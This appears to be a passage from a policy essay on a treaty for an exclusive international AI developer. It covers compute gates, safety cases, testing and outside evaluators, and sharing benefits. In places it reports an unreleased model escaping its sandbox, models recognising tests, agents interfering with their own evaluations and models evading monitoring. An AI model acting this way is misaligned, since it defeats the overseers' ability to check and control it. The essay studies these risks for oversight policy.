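Suppose the developer has a model trained with 10^26 effective FLOP and wants to train one with 10^27, a tenfold increase. If the treaty puts a gate at every doubling of effective compute, the developer must stop at 2, 4 and 8 times the starting level. If the gates come at every fourfold increase, it must stop only once, at 4 times the starting level.

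If a gate is set at every r-fold rise, the gates fall at r, r², r³ and so on, and the developer meets each one that is below its total growth. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in September 2025 that three companies had set such intervals for testing their models. The companies revise these policies, so the table shows the intervals as of her report.

| Interval | Company that used it, as reported in 2025 | Gates on the way to 10 times | Gates on the way to 100 times |
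|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | OpenAI | 3 (at 2, 4 and 8) | 6 |
| 4 times | Anthropic | 1 (at 4) | 3 |
| 6 times | Google DeepMind | 1 (at 6) | 2 |

At these companies, the intervals determined when staff had to run evaluations but did not require a full stop to development. Under a gated mandate, the developer would need permission to continue.

Placing gates closer together shrinks the jump that nobody has examined, but the developer has to produce something to examine at each gate. If it trained a separate model from scratch for every gate, the doubling rule would require runs of 2, 4, 8 and 10 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that algorithms did not improve. The total would be 24 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.4 times the compute of the final model alone. The fourfold rule would require a total of 14 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.4 times.

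The developer could save that compute by pausing a single large run at each gate. A run planned for 10^27 FLOP would reach the three doubling gates when it was 20, 40 and 80 percent complete. But testers might underestimate what a partly trained model could do, because it would not have been through the later training that improves performance in particular areas. They could give a copy of the model that training before testing it. This would take some extra compute, but it seems better than training every model from scratch.

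Placing gates closer together would also raise the total risk allowed if the tolerance at each gate stayed the same. If the members allowed a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each gate, three gates would allow a total of about three in a million for the same tenfold growth, even though the rule would look stricter. The members would do better to set one tolerance for the whole course of development and divide it among the gates.

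Better algorithms also count towards effective compute. The developer could go from 10^26 to 10^27 without a larger training run if its methods became ten times as efficient. It could also get there by using 2.5 times as much raw compute with methods four times as efficient. A gate based only on raw FLOP would miss much of this growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as saying that gains in compute efficiency seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research across the industry.

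Efficiency can also improve suddenly. Another gain as large as the transformer's factor of 7.2 would take the developer from 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^26 effective FLOP in its next run, past the gates at 2 and 4 times the starting level. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's policy called for new evaluations after any algorithmic breakthrough as well as after each doubling of effective compute. A treaty should have a similar rule that applies before anyone uses the new method in a large run.

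A drawback of effective compute is that someone must estimate it. Researchers can compare old and new methods in small experiments, but the gain may differ at full scale. If they underestimated the gain by a factor of two, the developer could pass a doubling gate without noticing. The quarterly reports and the list of abilities would then be the only safeguards.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

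In November 2026, OpenAI proposed gates for the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure progress towards them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it assigns a probability to the one that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

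In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects the main ways of auditing alignment to work less well and models to become better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes limits that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

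A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles, summarised in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

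A working monitor is a more practical milestone than MAGIC's proof of safety, because researchers can test whether a monitor catches bad behaviour they have deliberately planted, whereas nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. It is also a weaker milestone, because researchers may be able to detect misbehaviour with a monitor and still not know how to correct it.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for the first principle, since an unspecified limit that can loosen over time does not forbid anything yet. The second principle has the right structure for a gate, and a treaty could set the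 limit, name an inspector and specify the penalty.

Perplexity per token depends on how a model splits text, which matters more when competitors are being compared. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 70, where lower is better. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and the second appears to have gone far past a limit of 0.68. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters instead, but they would have to agree on the method and the test passages, whereas a sole developer could choose one method and keep it.

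OpenAI does not want a sole developer, though. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September. It wants the companies to set the pace together, while governments change the incentives and help with monitoring. The result would be gated development by several companies at once.

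### Pausing without rivals

OpenAI's experience shows that a pause can hurt a company that has competitors. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman describe a September pause in training and testing their most capable models, also after an escape, and say that it came "at a real competitive cost". The two reports may describe the same pause. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind.

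Some companies have allowed for competitive pressure in their safety policies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. That exception weakens the commitment most when competition is close. The best argument for combining gates with a monopoly is that an exclusive developer would not need the exception, because its member states would have forbidden anyone to overtake it.

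The argument depends on the ban, because rivals outside Brundage's coalition would limit how long it could pause, and some of them might be secret. Brundage also warns that a member with a secret project of its own could vote for delay to buy time to catch up. The board would then have to distinguish honest caution from sabotage, even though members might cite the same safety case for either.

Honest members would more often push for a gate to open, because every month it stayed closed would postpone the discoveries and profits that MAGIC had promised them. A government facing an epidemic or a recession might see a delayed model as a cure or a source of growth that the developer was withholding, and under the monopoly it would have no other supplier. The developer's own staff might be impatient too. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an organisation's incentives to favour people who make less cautious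 safety assessments, and a developer without competitors would still tend to promote them.

The developer could reduce this pressure by giving members other benefits while they wait. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC begin with narrow systems for scientific problems such as curing cancer, and share the results after checking them for danger. Brundage would release useful by-products during the security and safety steps, and use idle computing power for beneficial applications during a pause. A member that wanted the next model itself, perhaps for military reasons, would not be satisfied, and could threaten to withdraw its money or leave the treaty unless the board allowed development to continue.

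## What would show that a milestone has been met, and who would judge?

A gate is useful only if the evidence it requires would differ between a dangerous model and a safe one. A treaty could require a formal proof of safety, a safety case or a passing score on a set of tests. Hausenloy and colleagues chose the most demanding of these, formal proof, when they asked MAGIC to build "provably safe" models.

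### What a proof would establish

A formal proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions in steps that a computer can check. If the assumptions hold, so does the conclusion, even in situations that nobody has tested. But someone first has to state the conclusion precisely, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify what MAGIC would have to prove about its models.

A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, described what the task would involve. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the same terms. A verifier then proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least sets an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

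Suppose an AI controls a dam's gates, and the specification is that the water must never rise above a marked level. The world model covers rainfall, river flow and how fast the gates open. The developer might well be able to prove that the AI keeps the water below the mark in any storm up to a certain size. But if the world model assumes that the gates always open, and one jams, the valley could flood even though the proof is correct.

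A general-purpose model is much harder to specify. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows, what else they can find out and what they do next, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "help" that covers all this. Engineers might prove a more precise statement about the hardware and software around a model, such as "no data can leave this building except through this one channel". This proof of containment would be valuable, but users could still get bad advice from the model and act on it outside the building.

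Finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle. In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of famous theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem, within days or weeks. But Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries about what it means. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given statement. If MAGIC's staff wrote down the wrong definition of safety, a proof could pass the checker without showing that the system was safe. AI could help to draft the definition, but people would still have to decide whether the draft meant what they wanted, and they would have to be especially careful if the model under review had drafted it.

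In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues proposed a design that would not need a full mathematical specification. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would work out explanations for what it observes and estimate how likely a given statement is to be true. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea. The Scientist AI could be used as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. The developer would block the action if that probability was too high.

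A treaty could easily refer to such a figure. But people would still have to agree on what counts as harm, and the developer would have to show that the estimates were accurate for disasters that had never happened.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, is trying to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the steps ARC hopes to make possible. Researchers would track the structure a model gains during training and use it to predict the model's behaviour across a specified range of inputs. From this they would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without having to observe one. They would then train the model to reduce that estimate. Such training may teach the model to lower the estimate without becoming any safer, so a board would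 want to check the result with a second method that the developer had not used in training.

### What a safety case rests on

Nobody can yet prove a frontier model safe, so the realistic choice for a treaty is between tests and a safety case, which can include tests. In a safety case, the developer breaks the conclusion that a model is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

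The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all kinds of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain contexts. The claims partly back one another up. For example, a secretly misaligned model might still be too weak to do much, and monitoring might catch it if it tried.

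Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, which would matter a great deal to a developer charged with scaling up.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

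METR's reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

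The reason METR gave for agreeing would be a poor basis for opening a gate. Suppose that MAGIC's safety case for its current model depended on the model being too weak to do much damage even if it tried. If MAGIC then asked to train a model ten times larger, the board could no longer rely on that assumption. It would have to rely on the evidence about alignment and monitoring, which METR found inadequate. A treaty should therefore require a safety case for the next model that does not assume the model will be weak, or at least one that specifies how much stronger the model could get before that assumption failed.

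METR had already reached a similar verdict on another danger, that a model might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that part of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its staff's use of the model. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

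METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An exclusive developer could not count on such evidence. At a gate before training, no model would exist yet, and if the developer later kept the model inside its own site, there would be no public experience to learn from.

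In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same part of the August report. It again supports the conclusion that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning. Under a gated mandate, a disagreement like this would determine whether the developer was allowed to continue.

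### What passing a test shows

A test is easier to write into a treaty than a safety case, because everyone can read the test's result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and use, and audits in which people try to make a model's alignment fail. If a model passes a fixed test, concluding that it would also behave well elsewhere requires assuming that it did not recognise the test and that the test resembled real use.

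The assumption is often doubtful. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. AI agents have also interfered with their own evaluations.

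Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report from a security perspective, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning the models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a treaty named a particular test as its milestone, the test might be useless by the time the developer reached the gate. It would be safer for the treaty to describe the ability or behaviour and let the judges replace the tests.

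Even fairly good tests let some unsafe systems through. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 candidate systems are unsafe. The tests pass 95% of the 800 safe systems (760) and 30% of the unsafe ones (60), so 60 of the 820 systems that pass, or about 7%, are unsafe. The table shows what happens if the tests get worse at catching unsafe systems but still pass safe ones at the same rate.

| Unsafe systems that the tests pass (invented figures) | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Share of passed systems that are unsafe |
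|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 760 | 60 | 7% |
| 60% | 760 | 120 | 14% |
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 20% |

In the last row, safe and unsafe systems pass the tests equally often. A pass then carries no information, because 20% of the systems that pass are unsafe, the same share as before testing. This could happen if unsafe models had learned to recognise the tests and behave well during them.

Testing again helps only if the second round has different weaknesses from the first. If it had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first round's, only 18 of the 60 unsafe systems would pass again, along with 722 safe ones, and the unsafe share would fall to about 2%. But if all 60 had passed by recognising that they were being tested, and could do it again, they would all pass the second round, which would also reject 38 more safe systems. The unsafe share would then rise slightly, to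 nearly 8%.

The answer also depends on how many candidates were unsafe at the start. If half of them were, 24% of those left after the original tests would be unsafe. Nobody knows the starting share for systems stronger than any that exist, and a sole developer would build only a handful of them, too few for the board to learn it by counting. The board would have to start from a judgement about how reliable the training methods were. Members who disagreed about that could see the same test results and reasonably disagree about whether to open the gate.

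### What chance of catastrophe is acceptable

Brundage also asks what would count as a rigorous enough estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The invented example shows why this is difficult. If only one in a hundred unsafe systems would cause a catastrophe, a system that had passed the original tests would still carry a risk of about 7 in 10,000, roughly 700 times Brundage's figure. To meet that figure, the tests could pass only about 4 in every 10,000 unsafe systems, whereas in the example they pass 3,000.

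Testing alone could hardly show that a risk was so small. As a rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in n. About three million failure-free trials would support a rate below one in a million per task. But a model in wide use might perform a billion tasks. To keep the total risk below one in a million, the rate per task would have to be below about one in 10^15, which would take about 3 × 10^15 failure-free trials to show. Every trial would also have to resemble real use.

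So a claim to have met the one-in-a-million standard would have to rest on an argument about how the model works or how well the developer could contain it. Risk estimates based on such arguments can differ enormously. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because AI systems that improve AI might suddenly become far more capable. If one competent team put the risk of the next step at one in a million and another put it at one in a thousand, a numerical limit could not settle whether the standard had been met. The limit would still be useful, because both teams would have to explain which assumptions made their figures so different.

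Even people who trusted the estimate could also disagree about the limit. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths, and a new medicine might save more lives than that in a year. But extinction would also rule out all future generations, and most people exposed to the risk would never have agreed to it. Brundage describes the question as partly technical and partly normative. Technical experts have no special authority on the normative part.

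### Who could decide

The developer's own staff would know the most about a model and would have to write its safety case, but they should not also approve it. They have career incentives to do so, and they can overlook their own mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that one of the company's classifiers, which are automatic filters for dangerous content, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find errors that people missed, but its approval should not count for much when the question is whether that model is trustworthy.

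Hastings-Woodhouse would give the decision to a board of technical experts with binding authority. In her American design, Congress would grant the board its legal powers. For an international developer, the treaty would have to grant them. Unlike a reviewer who only writes reports, the board could refuse permission, but it would depend on the staff for information. To reduce that dependence, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Staff who disagreed with an assessment could also lodge a formal dissent, through a surrogate if they wanted to stay anonymous, and the project would have to resolve it.

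Outside evaluators could give the board a view independent of the developer's, but they would need access long before a model was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face incident, which arose so early in development that tests of the final model could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who only sends questions to the model cannot tell, for instance, whether monitoring covers everywhere staff use it.

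Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions.

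In November, OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

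| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for a team of six | No veto; METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Public reports; Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, to review internal alignment tests | Findings for both the company and the public |

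In its first assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence they would most want to check.

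At OpenAI, the dispute has been about evaluators' access. Sam Altman promised them employee-level access in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not keep that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. Apollo wants to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. A treaty could state that a gated developer's gate stays closed if the evaluators cannot see enough to reach a finding.

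Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that such evaluators can check a company at all. Gyges argues that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, that there are too few of them, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. A treaty could solve the last problem by guaranteeing access and funding that the developer could not withdraw. It could also pay for a larger staff.

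Evaluators' independence would be harder to secure under a monopoly than it is now, because the people best qualified to evaluate frontier models could build such models only by joining the developer they evaluate. The treaty could forbid them to join the developer for some years after evaluating it, but that would shut them out of frontier development for those years, and some would refuse to become evaluators on those terms.

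As a monopoly, the developer would have no lawful competitors and so no commercial reason to redact evidence. Some redactions would still be justified, because a secret project could use the same evidence. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If the developer's research was too dangerous to publish, the treaty could at least let a second team, with no part in the first assessment, examine the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed.

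Member states are better suited to choosing how much risk to accept than to deciding whether the evidence meets that limit, which should be left to the board. Their governments answer to at least some of the people who would bear the risk, which the experts do not. But most governments would struggle to check a safety case for a frontier model, and they would have political reasons to want a particular answer. Brundage suggests that higher-stakes decisions should need agreement from a wider range of people, and that randomly chosen citizens might make some of them, since they would have no stake beyond wanting humanity to thrive. Whoever sets the limit should do so before the developer has a model waiting for approval, because after that there would be more pressure to choose a limit the model meets.

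## What would a mandate to build advanced AI and share its benefits involve?

Under a benefit mandate, an exclusive developer would have to provide something of value to people around the world, and the treaty would have to specify what they receive and on what terms. A developer that satisfied every safety reviewer but kept its systems to itself would fail this mandate.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives an example of inventors who had no duty to share a beneficial technology and withheld it. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations. Other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon, who had independently invented a similar device, published the details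 in 1723. A monopoly on advanced AI would rule out this kind of independent invention, because nobody else could lawfully build an equivalent system.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technology, whether or not they helped to create it. Brundage adds that superhuman AI would expose everyone to danger, so everyone deserves compensation for the risk. A claim to material benefit is stronger than a claim to an opportunity to benefit, so the developer would not meet it by selling its models worldwide if most people could not afford or use them.

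### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues designed their Frontier AI Collaborative partly for people commercial developers neglect. A company may not train its models in their languages, may charge more than they can pay, or may restrict access so tightly that local developers cannot build on its models. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, pay AI companies for suitable technology, and work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need. Its main precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with vaccine makers and sometimes commits to buying a vaccine in advance, giving them a reason to develop it.

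The Collaborative might also give states a legitimate way to obtain powerful AI. Ho and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve from which a state can buy reactor fuel if its usual supply fails. A state that trusts the reserve has less reason to enrich uranium itself, with equipment that could also make material for bombs. Dependable access to AI could likewise make a national frontier project seem less necessary, though Ho and colleagues consider this use more speculative.

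Neither precedent involves a monopoly. Gavi can switch to another manufacturer, and a state can usually buy reactor fuel from several suppliers. The treaty for an exclusive developer would have to set the terms that competition sets in other markets.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, covers those terms in much more detail. Its stated aims are benefiting all humanity and "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology".

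The founding members would be the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and some countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by investing, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. He admits the group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a more representative one may not be feasible.

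The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI, and would own the resulting models. Its members could later vote to let a private company commercialise the technology. If they sold those rights cheaply, much of the profit meant for the world would go to that company's shareholders.

A non-member could accept the members' ban on unapproved training above 10^27 FLOP and be "in good standing", provided that it had verifiably kept to the ban and had not attacked a member, for example by hacking. The draft treaty promises such countries:

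- a fraction of the project's profits
- the right to buy access to models that the project chooses to open up, and to trade in new products developed by AI
- commitments not to use AI to violate their sovereignty or to persecute people on their soil
- a fair share of resources that become newly valuable

Countries not in good standing would receive none of this and would lose all AI-related trade. Members would receive everything on the list, plus profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better).

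The draft treaty's terms on access are weaker than those in MacAskill's own summary. The summary offers non-members in good standing "cheap restricted API access". An API is a connection through which a customer's software can use a model on the developer's computers. The draft only lets these non-members buy access and sets no limit on the price. Because the developer would have a monopoly, that omission could matter more to its customers than all the other promises.

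### What the developer could share

Brundage ends his plan with several ways of spreading the benefits of superhuman AI, from solving problems centrally to publishing a model's weights. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also covers sharing money and the resources for building AI, such as chips. Some of these options would spread dangerous abilities much more than others, and some could not be undone.

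| Benefit | What recipients can do with it | Main danger | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published discoveries | Use the result, such as a new medicine | Some findings also help to make weapons | No |
| Remote access to the strongest model | Solve their own problems, within usage limits | Misuse, or training an imitation on its outputs | Yes |
| Remote access to a weaker model | The same, with looser limits but less ability | Misuse, usually on a smaller scale | Yes |
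| A weaker model in a secure local data centre | Get faster responses, closer to the user | Theft of the weights | Only if the site stays secure |
| Openly released weights | Run and modify the model without permission | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |
| Shares of profit | Spend the money on anything | Corruption, or spending on a secret project | Future payments only |
| The right to buy chips | Run models, or train new ones | A secret frontier project | Future sales only |

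Published discoveries can help people who never use a computer. If the developer's AI designed a better malaria vaccine, a clinic could give it to patients without knowing anything about AI. But Brundage does not think it would be realistic, or ethical, for one organisation to anticipate every problem people need to solve. He would therefore give outsiders some direct access to the most capable models, probably with usage limits, and freer access to weaker versions. A weaker version might be a smaller model, or the same model with less computing power for each answer.

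Remote access is safer for the developer because the developer can end it, but this also makes it risky for recipients. A hospital system that depended on a remote model would stop working if it lost its connection in a political dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could end up more vulnerable than before if it planned around benefits that powerful states then withdrew. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 to establish enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing power, data and models.

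Local copies of the model in secure data centres would offer some protection against a sudden cut-off, but someone could steal the weights. A contract with a long notice period might be a better compromise for most uses. The developer could still immediately block an individual user for trying to build a weapon, but it would have to give a government, say, a year's warning before ending access for its whole country.

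Chips need the strictest conditions, because a recipient could use them to compete with the developer. Renting out computing power in the cloud carries less risk than selling the chips. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can adjust or withdraw cloud access, and could classify a customer's workload to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

### What the profit share would be worth

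MacAskill reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. He does not forecast a profit, but suppose, as an illustration, that the project distributes an annual profit of $100 billion and that 180 countries with a total of 7 billion people qualify.

The reserved share is then $10 billion. Dividing half of it equally among 180 countries gives each about $27.8 million. Dividing the other $5 billion by population, among 7 billion people, gives about 71 cents a person.

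| Population of the country | From the equal half | From the population half | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $27.8 million | $0.7 million | $28.5 million | $28.49 |
| 50 million | $27.8 million | $35.7 million | $63.5 million | $1.27 |
| 1.4 billion | $27.8 million | $1,000 million | $1,028 million | $0.73 |

For most people, this would be a very small benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite World Bank figures that one in ten people live on less than $3 a day. In the country of 50 million, the annual payment would cover less than half a day at that level. To pay everyone there $3 a day under the same formula, the project would have to make a profit of about $86 trillion a year, which is most of the world's current economic output.

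The United States, with 52% of the equity, would receive $52 billion, or roughly $150 for each American. It would have paid for its stake, while countries in good standing would get theirs free. Still, under the promise to benefit all humanity, the payout per person would be over a hundred times larger in the United States than in a typical large non-member country.

A monopoly on AGI may earn far more than $100 billion in profit. If the profit were $10 trillion, the country of 50 million would receive $127 a person. Dennis and colleagues put average annual income in the poorest group of countries at $1,145 or less, so the payment would add at least 11% to average income there. The profit could also be zero for years if the project spent all its income on the next model. The 10% share is therefore worth a lot only if AI transforms the economy and the project both captures and distributes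 much of the gain.

For countries that buy a lot of AI, a lower price would be better than a dividend. Suppose $20 billion of the $100 billion profit came from sales to countries in good standing. If the developer sold them the same services at cost, they would save $20 billion, while their 10% share would fall by only $2 billion. A benefit mandate should therefore limit the developer's prices as well as divide its profits. Countries with few AI users would gain less from the lower price, so they would still need the dividend.

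Dennis and colleagues discuss a similar idea for private companies. Under the "Windfall Clause", an AI company would promise in advance to donate much of its profit above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies might agree early because they would seem unlikely to reach the threshold. A treaty could combine the two approaches by reserving 10% of ordinary profits, and a much larger share of exceptional profits, for countries in good standing.

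### Whether access would help the people who need it most

Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help poor countries much. They say these countries face much more fundamental obstacles, which would take substantial resources to remove. Even if the Collaborative worked, other development programmes might do more good with the same money.

Figures on internet use support this objection. According to Dennis and colleagues, about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study there found that 47% of urban residents but only 12% of rural residents had access. Many people also lack electricity or a device that can run AI applications well.

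Price is another barrier. In January 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription would have cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. The price of using a model of a given ability has been falling quickly, partly because companies compete. A monopoly on models beyond the limit would remove that competition. Charging less in poorer countries would help, although Dennis and colleagues point out that customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.

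One reply is that technology can get round some of the obstacles that hold back other kinds of aid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of telephones, which have helped people in low-income countries earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies. People can also benefit from an AI system without using it themselves. A health ministry could use one to plan how it buys medicines, and villages without internet access would get the medicines.

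Dennis and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that benefit sharing might be redundant because AI is already spreading by itself. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, a model with openly available weights, and the leading commercial models are available in most countries. But AI spreads this way because many companies are free to build and release models. Under an exclusive developer, only models below the limit would continue to spread like this, so deliberate sharing would be more necessary than it is now.

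The objection holds against a promise of access alone, but not against one that includes money for infrastructure and training. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and capacity-building, and outlines what countries need to have in place first. Dennis and colleagues recommend immediately funding basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, since both are promising and low-risk. An AI developer would have no special skill at laying cables or training teachers, so it would do better to pay organisations that already do such work and concentrate on systems they could use.

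### Whether sharing would spread dangerous abilities

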